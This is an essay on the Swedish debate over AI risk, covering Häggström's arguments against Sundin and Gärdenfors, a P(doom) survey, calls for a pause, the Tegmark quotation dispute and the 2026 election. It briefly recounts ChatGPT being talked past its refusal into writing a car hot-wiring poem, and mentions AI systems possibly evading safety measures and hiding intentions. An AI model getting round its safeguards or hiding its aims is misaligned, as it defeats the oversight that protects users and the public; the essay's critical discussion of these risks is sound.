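The test is a good way to expose a bad inference. An argument that would also prove Einstein unintelligent cannot prove that GPT-4 is, though GPT-4 might still be unintelligent for some other reason. Saying that a thermostat is "only physics" or made of unintelligent parts is also a poor argument against its intelligence, but the failure of that argument does not make the thermostat intelligent. Evidence that a system is intelligent has to come from what it can do.

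Such evidence is much stronger now than in 2023. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks and two colleagues from computer science and linguistics argued in *Nature* that some artificial systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. People can dispute where the four set the standard, but if intelligence means the ability to solve problems, Sundin's "not even a little" can no longer be defended.

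A machine that can outmanoeuvre people is dangerous whether or not a philosopher would call what it does thinking. In chapter 9 of *Tänkande maskiner*, Häggström imagines the philosopher John Searle on a hill with a megaphone in the middle of the paperclip apocalypse, telling everyone to stay calm because these are only machines and their desires are not real desires.

Häggström concludes that all seven arguments rely on something unique in human intelligence that machines cannot reach, something so elusive that it seems almost supernatural. In a debate with David Sumpter, he called it "a secret sauce". His opponents make the same accusation against him and others who see intelligence in AI. In *Dagens Nyheter* in August 2023, the philosopher of religion Johan Eddebo wrote of gnomes, trolls, miracles and spirits.

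### Gärdenfors and the complexity of the brain

Peter Gärdenfors, professor emeritus of cognitive science at Lund University, specifies what he thinks machines lack, so the charge of relying on a secret sauce does not fit him. In *Why AI won't take over the world*, a book review for the Swedish magazine *Sans*, Gärdenfors (2024) names Häggström among the researchers who claim that AI will soon develop into AGI. He finds Häggström's definition of AGI more precise than Bostrom's, but says that nobody in the field has any constructive ideas about how to build AGI.

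Gärdenfors takes his main argument from the book he is reviewing, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by the AI researcher Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith. They argue that human intelligence arises in a very complex system, in which the brain interacts with the body, and the body with other people and the surrounding world. Mathematical models cannot capture such a system, they say, so AI will never reproduce human intelligence. Gärdenfors adds that artificial neurons are radical simplifications of living cells, and that AI has no counterpart to substances such as dopamine and oxytocin, which play a large role in the brain.

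The technical part of the argument concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a system is ergodic if data collected about it eventually become representative of how it behaves. Throws of a die are ergodic, because a long enough record shows how often each number comes up. Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers can model only ergodic systems and that most natural systems are not ergodic. Human conversation, for instance, varies so much with the situation that nobody could collect enough data to teach an AI system to handle it. Gärdenfors thinks they are probably right about nature, but says they cannot prove it. He says an insect's overall behaviour might be ergodic even if its individual cells are not.

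Häggström does not seem to have answered the review directly. In his English blog post, he had said that a successful argument must rule out intelligence in AI without also ruling it out in humans. Gärdenfors's argument passes this test, because a brain is already part of the complex system that produces human intelligence and does not need a mathematical model of it. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on whether its premises are true.

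One part of Gärdenfors's case does fail the test. He says neural networks cannot handle situations outside their training data because they depend on statistical patterns. But people also learn from a limited past and live in the same unpredictable world. If that made it impossible to deal with anything new, people could not do it either. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that brains use some process no computer can carry out. The complexity of cells and the importance of dopamine do not establish that.

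In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) makes a related objection, that Landgrebe and Smith show only that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible. A machine also doesn't have to reproduce human intelligence to outdo it. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human without a model of a grandmaster's brain.

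Gärdenfors may also be asking a different question from Häggström. Bergström (2025), reviewing Gärdenfors's book *Kan AI tänka?* ("Can AI Think?"), reports that Gärdenfors sees no definite answer, since it depends on what one means by thinking. A machine might never think as humans do and still be better than them at what matters for taking control.

His more specific claims are easier to check. Some come from the review in *Sans* and others from Lund University's interview article *AI lacks common sense*.

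| Gärdenfors's claim about AI | The position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| It cannot think in terms of cause and effect, as a two-year-old can | Models find and repair faults in large programs, which involves working out what caused a failure and what a change will do |
| It loses track of the context in a long conversation | Models often complete day-long software tasks |
| It cannot deal with problems outside its training | Models have proved mathematical conjectures that nobody had proved before |
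| It has particular difficulty with sarcasm | Models often recognise sarcasm in writing |
| It needs human supervision when it reviews mammograms | Radiologists still took part in the large Swedish trial that Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026, so the trial did not test AI alone |
| It cannot make physical tools as crows do | Robotics still lags well behind language models |
| It has no feelings or consciousness | Performance on tasks cannot settle this |

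The claims about reasoning and language have aged badly, while those about bodies and physical surroundings have held up better. Gärdenfors prefers the term "common sense" to "intelligence", but changing the term may not help. Häggström had already complained in 2023 that "common sense" tends to become a catch-all for whatever humans still do better than AI. People could then keep saying that AI lacks it until AI outperforms them at everything.

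Gärdenfors and Häggström are closer on one danger. Gärdenfors told Lund University that the risk is not that AI becomes too intelligent but that "we humans become too stupid", and that people already let simple systems make choices for them. His concern resembles the gradual disempowerment Häggström described in Lund, although Gärdenfors insists that humans ultimately decide how to use the systems.

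### Fifty researchers and one number

By the autumn of 2026, journalists were asking researchers to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. After a warning from Anthropic, Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that interest was growing in P(doom), a person's estimate of that probability. On 11 November the daily *Svenska Dagbladet* published answers from about 50 researchers in relevant fields. Its reporter, Henning Eklund, defined P(doom) as the probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. A respondent could therefore give a high figure without expecting everyone to die.

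Häggström (2026) reports in *Tre svar på frågan om matematiker är mer benägna än andra* ("Three Answers to the Question of Whether Mathematicians Are More Inclined than Others") that the answers varied widely. The three highest came from the Chalmers mathematicians Häggström, Torbjörn Lundh and Johan Wästlund.

At the other end, Panagiotis Papapetrou of Stockholm University answered zero. According to Eklund, Papapetrou's reason was that no one had clearly demonstrated that AI systems can deliberately get around safety measures, hide their intentions or act in ways humans cannot control. Häggström allowed that Eklund might have misreported the reasoning, but called it a strange double error. He thought an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that summer had already shown such abilities, and wondered how deep in the sand Papapetrou had kept his head.

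His other objection is that a lack of proof that something can happen does not make its probability zero. If the football club Hammarby is about to play IFK Göteborg, and nobody has clearly shown that Göteborg has the strength to win so late in the season, it does not follow that Göteborg has no chance of winning.

The objection about probability is the stronger of the two. A successful attack on a company's computers is still far from a permanent loss of human control, so the summer's events did not by themselves justify assigning a high probability to catastrophe. But a probability of zero is hard to defend, however one interprets those events. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a catastrophe after new evidence is proportional to the probability before it, so someone who starts at exactly zero will stay there whatever the evidence.

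AI researcher Fredrik Heintz, now a professor of computer science at Linköping University, debated Musk's warnings with Häggström on the radio in 2017. In *Svensk professor om AI-risken* ("Swedish Professor on the AI Risk") (Söderlund, 2026), he calls the risk low but says one cannot rule it out. He does not fear that AI will wipe out humanity, but the unpredictability of some models worries him, and he wants more outside experts to evaluate them.

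Eklund asked the three Chalmers mathematicians why their answers were so high. Häggström replied, in a letter he later published on his blog, that he did not think mathematicians were generally more clear-sighted than others. But he suggested why computer scientists might give low estimates, in case many of the respondents came from that field. AI research went through two deep slumps, now called the AI winters, in 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. People later blamed them on researchers who had promised too much, and Häggström thinks this created a taboo against speculating about future AI. Most of the researchers who lived through the winters have retired or died, but he believes the taboo survives in their old departments. Someone who refuses to discuss AI more advanced than today's can easily come to assume that progress will soon stop.

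He admitted that his evidence was anecdotal and that he could not be certain. Prominent computer scientists such as Hinton warn of the danger, so the taboo is not universal. Explaining why people hold a belief also does not show whether it is true. Computer scientists could equally say that mathematicians trust abstract arguments too much.

Wästlund could not rule out that the three colleagues had influenced one another, but he thought their answers had more to do with a mathematical way of thinking. At school in the 1980s, he wrote a short Pascal program that played five-in-a-row. It scored each empty square by how well a move there would help build its own row or block the opponent's, and chose the highest-scoring one without ever looking ahead. Even so, it surprised him and his classmates, who had thought the game required planning and understanding the opponent's intentions. He kept thinking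 that his own brain might also be the product of a simple calculation, repeated billions of times.

He later experimented with cellular automata, toy worlds with their own laws of nature. Structures sometimes appeared that copied themselves and took over the screen. He concluded that people underestimate possibilities they have not yet seen. Nobody has seen a robot gather its own materials and build another like itself, but Wästlund wrote that mathematicians such as John von Neumann and John Conway had used cellular automata to prove it possible. He therefore fears, among other things, an ecosystem of robots that maintains itself and builds new robots.

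A proof about a toy world does not show how hard the same thing would be with real metal and electricity, or how likely it is before 2050. The story of the Pascal program can support either side. Wästlund takes it to show how much simple rules can produce. Sundin could reply that the program only seemed to understand the game, and Wästlund himself calls its apparent understanding an illusion.

Not all mathematicians who take the question seriously arrive at a high figure. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) agrees with Jacob Tsimerman, who is leaving mathematical research for AI safety, that mathematicians' training equips them to contribute. He also accepts the argument that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. But until recently he worried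 more about climate change, and he joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute partly because he did not know how worried he should be about AI.

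## What does he want done, and how has his advice changed?

In the final chapter of *Tänkande maskiner* (2021), Häggström advised readers to drop the idea of halting AI development altogether, even if the book's catastrophe scenarios had shaken them enough to want it. He was not at all sure that the benefits of further AI outweighed the risks, but he thought the incentives to continue were so strong that only a collapse of civilisation could realistically stop it. Anyone who campaigned for a halt would be up against the whole world. He thought it made more sense to accept that development would go on and try to influence its direction.

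On 1 March 2023, Häggström translated the passage into English on his blog and called it misguided, then revealed that he had written it himself. He still thought that slowing AI by law or other means was a "precarious undertaking", partly because countries were competing. But he now thought the risks were so alarming, and technical solutions seemed so uncertain, that people should no longer rule out regulation as a way to gain time.

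He had become more pessimistic about solving alignment while development continued, though he did not claim that a halt had become easier to achieve. In 2021 he thought AGI was probably decades away, which left researchers a long time to work on alignment. If only a few years remain, trying for a halt can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail.

### The spring of 2023

He first showed signs of the change in a lecture on ChatGPT and alignment on 16 December 2022, just over two weeks after ChatGPT's release. By February he was arguing in *Göteborgs-Posten* about OpenAI's part in the race towards AGI. During that exchange, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, set out the company's view of the race and its dangers.

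Häggström left OpenAI's document out of his final reply in the newspaper for lack of space and commented on it on his blog instead, borrowing a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander imagines ExxonMobil publishing an excellent statement on climate change, in which it promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. A reader might welcome the tone but wonder why the company thinks climate change isn't a real threat yet, how anyone will know when it is, and whether the company will keep pumping oil until then. The comparison shows the weakness of promising to be careful later without saying when. It does not show that OpenAI was insincere, and Häggström referred his readers to Alexander's longer discussion of which parts of this first reaction were fair.

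His article in *Ny Teknik* followed on 24 March, under a headline that translates as "We Cannot Take It for Granted That We Will Survive an Insufficiently Secured GPT-5". He agreed with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI was probably more important than electricity or fire, and thought it could become the key to solving the great environmental and social problems. He thought AGI would be the best thing ever to happen to humanity if alignment succeeded, but would probably be the end of humanity if it failed.

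That same month he signed the open letter calling for a pause. *AI*, an interview with him from the end of March in the University of Gothenburg's magazine, GU Journal, reported that almost two thousand researchers and technology figures were demanding a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It likened the danger to that of nuclear weapons.

A six-month pause could have shown that rival companies were able to stop together, but it could hardly have given researchers enough time to solve a problem that Häggström thinks may be harder than the Apollo programme.

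Sundin attacked the letter in *Aftonbladet* in April, partly because he thought the danger was a fantasy. According to FUF, a Swedish association for development issues that summarised the exchange, he also argued that a pause would give China, Russia and other malicious actors a chance to catch up with the democracies, and that useful breakthroughs might never happen. His argument about rivals does not depend on his view of whether GPT-4 can think, since someone who fully accepts Häggström's account of the danger could still worry that a pause would put less careful developers in the lead.

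### An emergency brake

By the time of his Lund lecture in May 2025, Häggström wanted society to "pull the emergency brake" (*dra i nödbromsen*) on developing the most powerful AI systems so that alignment research could catch up. He was not asking hospitals to give up diagnostic programs, and he did not rule out building superintelligence later, provided that people had solved alignment first.

He said political conditions were bad and getting worse. Companies were racing one another, as were countries, mainly the USA and China, and the international climate had hardened since Donald Trump's return to the presidency. He called the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 a low point, because politicians there had outbid one another with promises of billions for AI while neglecting safety. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety.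 Häggström placed his hope in public opinion, since polls seemed to show that people opposed creating superhumanly intelligent AI. He ended by asking his listeners to spread the message.

In the first *Opulens* essay, published on 19 January 2026, Häggström called for strong intervention by legislators and other parts of society. The editors chose its headline, *AI-utvecklingen måste stävjas snarast möjligt* ("AI Progress Must Be Reined In Without Delay"). He found it unacceptable that eight billion people should risk annihilation because a few thousand developers in northern California would not restrain themselves. He thought that even if alignment succeeded, a world of abundance without human labour would need major redistributive policies, which politicians would have to put in place well in advance.

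Most of his argument about feasibility in that essay is a reply to Adam Cwejman, political editor of *Göteborgs-Posten*. In a podcast the two had recently recorded, Cwejman listed the political and market forces that stand in the way of changing course and concluded that "the die is cast". Häggström accepted that these obstacles existed, but replied that nobody had yet seriously tried to overcome them and that people can still choose not to create dangerous superintelligence, since it does not yet exist. He cited the *Opulens* columnist Nette Wermeld Enström, who had written that passivity is also a choice.

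Cwejman's position is close to the one Häggström held in 2021. Häggström's answer to it is sound, because a prediction that nobody can stop AI becomes more likely to come true if everyone who believes it stops trying. But the answer does not show that success is likely, and Häggström gave no estimate of the odds.

The writer Patrik Stigsson replied on 10 February in an article titled *Är AI ett hot?* ("Is AI a Threat?"). Opulens introduced him as disagreeing with Häggström's view that the race to superintelligence must be curbed.

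In July Häggström became more specific about who should act. He wrote in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, his translation of a second *Opulens* essay, that the companies seemed unwilling to stop voluntarily, so governments would have to intervene and eventually reach international agreements. In June Anthropic had published a report on AI that helps to build its successors, and news outlets around the world had run headlines saying the company wanted a pause. Häggström pointed out that Anthropic had said only that it would be good for the world to have the option of pausing. The company refused to pause alone, because competitors with weaker safety standards would catch up.

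Häggström does not give a detailed plan in the Lund lecture or the two essays. He does not say how powerful a system must be before the slowdown applies to it, who would check that a company or country was complying, or what would happen to one that refused. These gaps matter more in 2026 than they did in 2023, when the aim was to persuade people that slowing down was worth discussing.

### Too early or too late

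In July, Häggström said he would far rather people stopped too early than too late. A technology optimist might want to stop at the last safe moment, but Häggström argued that nobody can identify that moment, so in practice people will stop either before or after it.

Häggström's English paper from the previous summer, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), helps to explain the preference. In it, he asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest family members when a canal bridge begins to lift and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would decline.

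The driver in the example at least asks the passengers, and that matters in the AI case. But the example makes the choice too easy, because the reward is only five minutes. Advanced AI might cure diseases that kill people every day, so people could die because of a delay. About 60 million people die each year. A 1% risk of killing all eight billion amounts to 80 million expected deaths, or about 16 months of deaths from every cause. At 10%, the figure is 800 million, or about 13 years of deaths.

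Even on the very generous assumption that AI developed without delay would prevent every one of those deaths, removing a 10% risk would justify waiting up to 13 years, without counting future generations. At 1% the case for a long delay would be much weaker. Häggström puts the risk at 10% or more, so his preference for stopping early follows, but someone with a far lower estimate could reasonably disagree about how long to wait.

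### Competition with China

Häggström was worried about competition between companies before he wanted to stop it. In his 2023 chapter in Fri Tanke's *Tänkande maskiner*, he wrote that it could push developers to neglect safety in order to finish first. He did not think good intentions would protect OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic from this pressure, although all three had said they wanted AI to benefit humanity. Meta had added to the competition by releasing its model Llama 2 openly, so that anyone could develop it further.

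He was calmer about China. He wrote that people should neither ignore nor exaggerate Chinese competition, because the leading Chinese companies probably lacked the resources to overtake the Americans in the next few years. The most advanced development was happening in the United States, specifically in California, so rules in one country could reach most of it.

That judgement covered only the next few years, so it does not answer Sundin's objection that Chinese companies could catch up if American ones alone paused for long enough. The objection does not apply to an agreement that binds both countries. Häggström now asks for such agreements, though in Lund and in *Opulens* he did not explain what would persuade China and the United States to sign one.

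### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Adam Wickberg, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argued in June 2023 that only the technology companies profit from the image of a dangerous superintelligence. KTH's *The threat of a hostile AI turns into a PR stunt* (2023), which presents his newspaper article, starts the argument with the hype around language models. OpenAI's stated goal is to build AGI, and Altman promises that it will raise humanity's prosperity to unimagined heights. Investors and customers who hear that the product may become too powerful to control also hear that it is very powerful.

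The technology columnist Björn Jeffrey made a similar charge against Anthropic in 2026, calling its June report "today's cry wolf" and noting that the company had issued such warnings several times in three years. Häggström answered in his July essay that three years was not an unreasonable lead time for a warning of this size. He accepted that Anthropic might well have commercial motives, but thought this didn't need settling because many independent researchers, including Nobel laureates, had reached the same conclusion about the danger.

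This is a good answer to the claim that the warnings are only marketing. Häggström was suspicious of OpenAI's motives in 2023, and his case does not depend on trusting any company. Wickberg is still partly right about who profits, because a company that warns of catastrophe and keeps building gains a reputation for powerful technology without having to stop. That reputation would be far less profitable if governments acted on the warnings as Häggström wants.

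### Present harms

A related objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Researchers have long argued over this. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalled that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson once thought the two fields were more or less the same, then discovered that their members "despise each other".

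Häggström's 2023 chapter also discussed nearer harms. He described a study in which the image generator Dall-E 2, asked for a picture of a chief executive, produced a man more than 97% of the time, although the real share of men in the job was given as 71%. He wanted developers to correct this, but noted that they would first have to decide on the right share, such as the actual 71% or an even split between men and women. He saw no objective answer. He also mentioned the sharp criticism of working conditions for people who rate a model's answers, work that companies had largely placed in low-wage countries.

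He thought society could more or less live with the damage from badly behaved language models, and it would never have made him write thick books about AI risk. The failures worried him more as a sign of what was to come, because companies that cannot make a chatbot follow simple rules are poorly prepared to control something far more capable. For example, ChatGPT's developers had trained it not to help with crime, and it refused to write a poem about hot-wiring a car. When the user reminded it that it was only supposed to deliver the poem, it wrote the poem.

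In July 2026 Häggström described the disagreement differently. He said one camp thinks AI is dangerous because it is not intelligent enough and therefore hallucinates and discriminates, while his own camp thinks it is dangerous because it is becoming too intelligent. When a Swedish computer science professor told him his arguments seemed inspired by science fiction, he replied that Hollywood had taken up the question because computer scientists had neglected it for decades.

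He once hoped that the two camps could form a united front, since both criticise the companies and want far-reaching regulation, but he now doubts it. He argues that the first camp, by belittling what AI can do, hinders the public understanding that a change of course requires, and that it bears "a grave responsibility" for this. His example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was dangerous because of what it could do rather than because of its mistakes. Anthropic withheld it from general release in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking, and gave access only to a small number of trusted cybersecurity firms.

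His division leaves out people who accept that AI is becoming very capable but still put present harms first. Police facial recognition, for example, may threaten people's rights more the better it works.

### What Max Tegmark said

The dispute over Max Tegmark, a Swedish-born physicist and a leading figure behind the pause letter, shows how the Swedish debate can go wrong. On 1 August 2023 Tegmark presented an episode of *Sommar*, a Swedish Radio programme in which a guest speaks at length about their life and thoughts. Near the beginning he said he believed that the AI that people are trying to build "will probably annihilate all of humanity pretty soon". Sundin quoted this in *Quillette* in March 2024 and commented that there were no qualifications and no "10 percent risk", "just the promise of certain doom".

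Häggström checked the programme and agreed that the quotation was authentic and well translated. But Tegmark had said *antagligen*, "probably", which expresses uncertainty. Less than half a minute later, Tegmark asked how people could change direction towards a more hopeful future. He then said that if humanity avoided the precipice, its future could be much better than its past. Later still, after speaking of an uncle and a cousin who died of cancer, he said that a superintelligence under human control might cure all diseases and lift everyone out of poverty.

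Sundin had a point about the tone. Tegmark gave a very dark forecast in the first two minutes on the radio, and "probably" suggests a risk well above 10%. But the forecast was for the present course, and much of what followed was about changing it, so "certain doom" was a serious misreport.

Häggström went further and accused Sundin of lying in the hope that *Quillette*'s readers would not know Swedish. The evidence for that is weaker. Sundin himself printed the word "probably" directly above the comment it contradicts, which looks more like carelessness than a plan to deceive. His omission of the hopeful passages fits the accusation better, because his readers could not easily have discovered it.

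Häggström is not always generous to his opponents. When a commenter on his blog suggested that everyone in the dispute was just playing a role, he answered that the conflict was deeply serious and that Sundin's camp wanted to speed up development at any cost, without any thought of safety. Sundin had written in *Aftonbladet* that the right actors should use AI in the right way, which is vague but shows some concern for how people use it. In November 2026 Häggström was still calling opponents AI risk deniers, this time several respondents to the *Svenska Dagbladet* survey.

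In December 2023 the government appointed Sundin to its AI commission. Häggström called the appointment a small sign of dysfunction. But a commission on national AI policy can reasonably include an enthusiast, and one seat does not show that the government shared Sundin's view of the risk.

### The 2026 election

Häggström put his proposal to Sweden's politicians during the 2026 election campaign. He raised the question of a pause in the first of three Saturday programmes on AI by Ekot, Swedish Radio's news service. Two weeks later, on 5 September, the host, Erika Mårtensson, asked representatives of all eight parliamentary parties to raise a hand if they thought pausing the most powerful systems was a good idea. Only Anton Bylin of the Green Party did (Heath 2026, *Då är loppet redan kört*, "Then the Race Is Already Over").

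Niels Paarup-Petersen of the Centre Party argued that the USA and China would carry on regardless. Erik Slottner, the Christian Democrat minister responsible for digitalisation, did not believe AI would threaten humanity's existence during the coming term of office. If it did, he said, the race was already over, and it would be naive to think one Swedish minister could influence the Chinese government.

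Carl Heath, who had submitted a question to the series, does not think a pause is realistic either, but he rejected Slottner's conclusion. He argued that Sweden cannot abolish pandemics, wars or financial crises, but still prepares to detect them, limit the damage and recover. This is sensible advice for most of what AI might do to a country, but it does not address Häggström's main worry, because humanity cannot recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control.

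The programmes are also relevant to the complaint that existential risk crowds out present harms. The parties had to take a position on Häggström's pause, but Mårtensson never asked them a question from the researcher Marie Eneman about oversight of the state's new powers, including the real-time facial recognition that the police had been allowed to use since July. Extinction did not take up most of the time, though. According to Heath, the debate was liveliest on taxes, jobs and schools, which politicians have argued about for generations.

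Four days later, Arpi (2026) noticed much the same thing in *AI-revolutionen kräver mer än politikersvar* ("The AI Revolution Demands More than Politicians' Answers"), published in the online magazine *Kvartal*. He wrote that AI companies were warning that humans might lose control, but that in the Swedish campaign the question soon turned into a fight over business conditions.

Häggström and Anders Ådahl, a Centre Party member of parliament, planned to hold a public conversation on 11 September, two days before the election. Its opening question was also why AI had received so little attention in the campaign. Chalmers' *Politiken möter vetenskapen* (2026) ("Politics Meets Science") described Ådahl as one of the few members who had raised the issue. Chalmers published that notice on 26 August, before the event, so it doesn't include the speakers' answers. Ådahl's role in parliament suggests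 a partial answer. He is deputy chair of the committee on industry and trade, which deals with AI as a matter of business, innovation and competitiveness.
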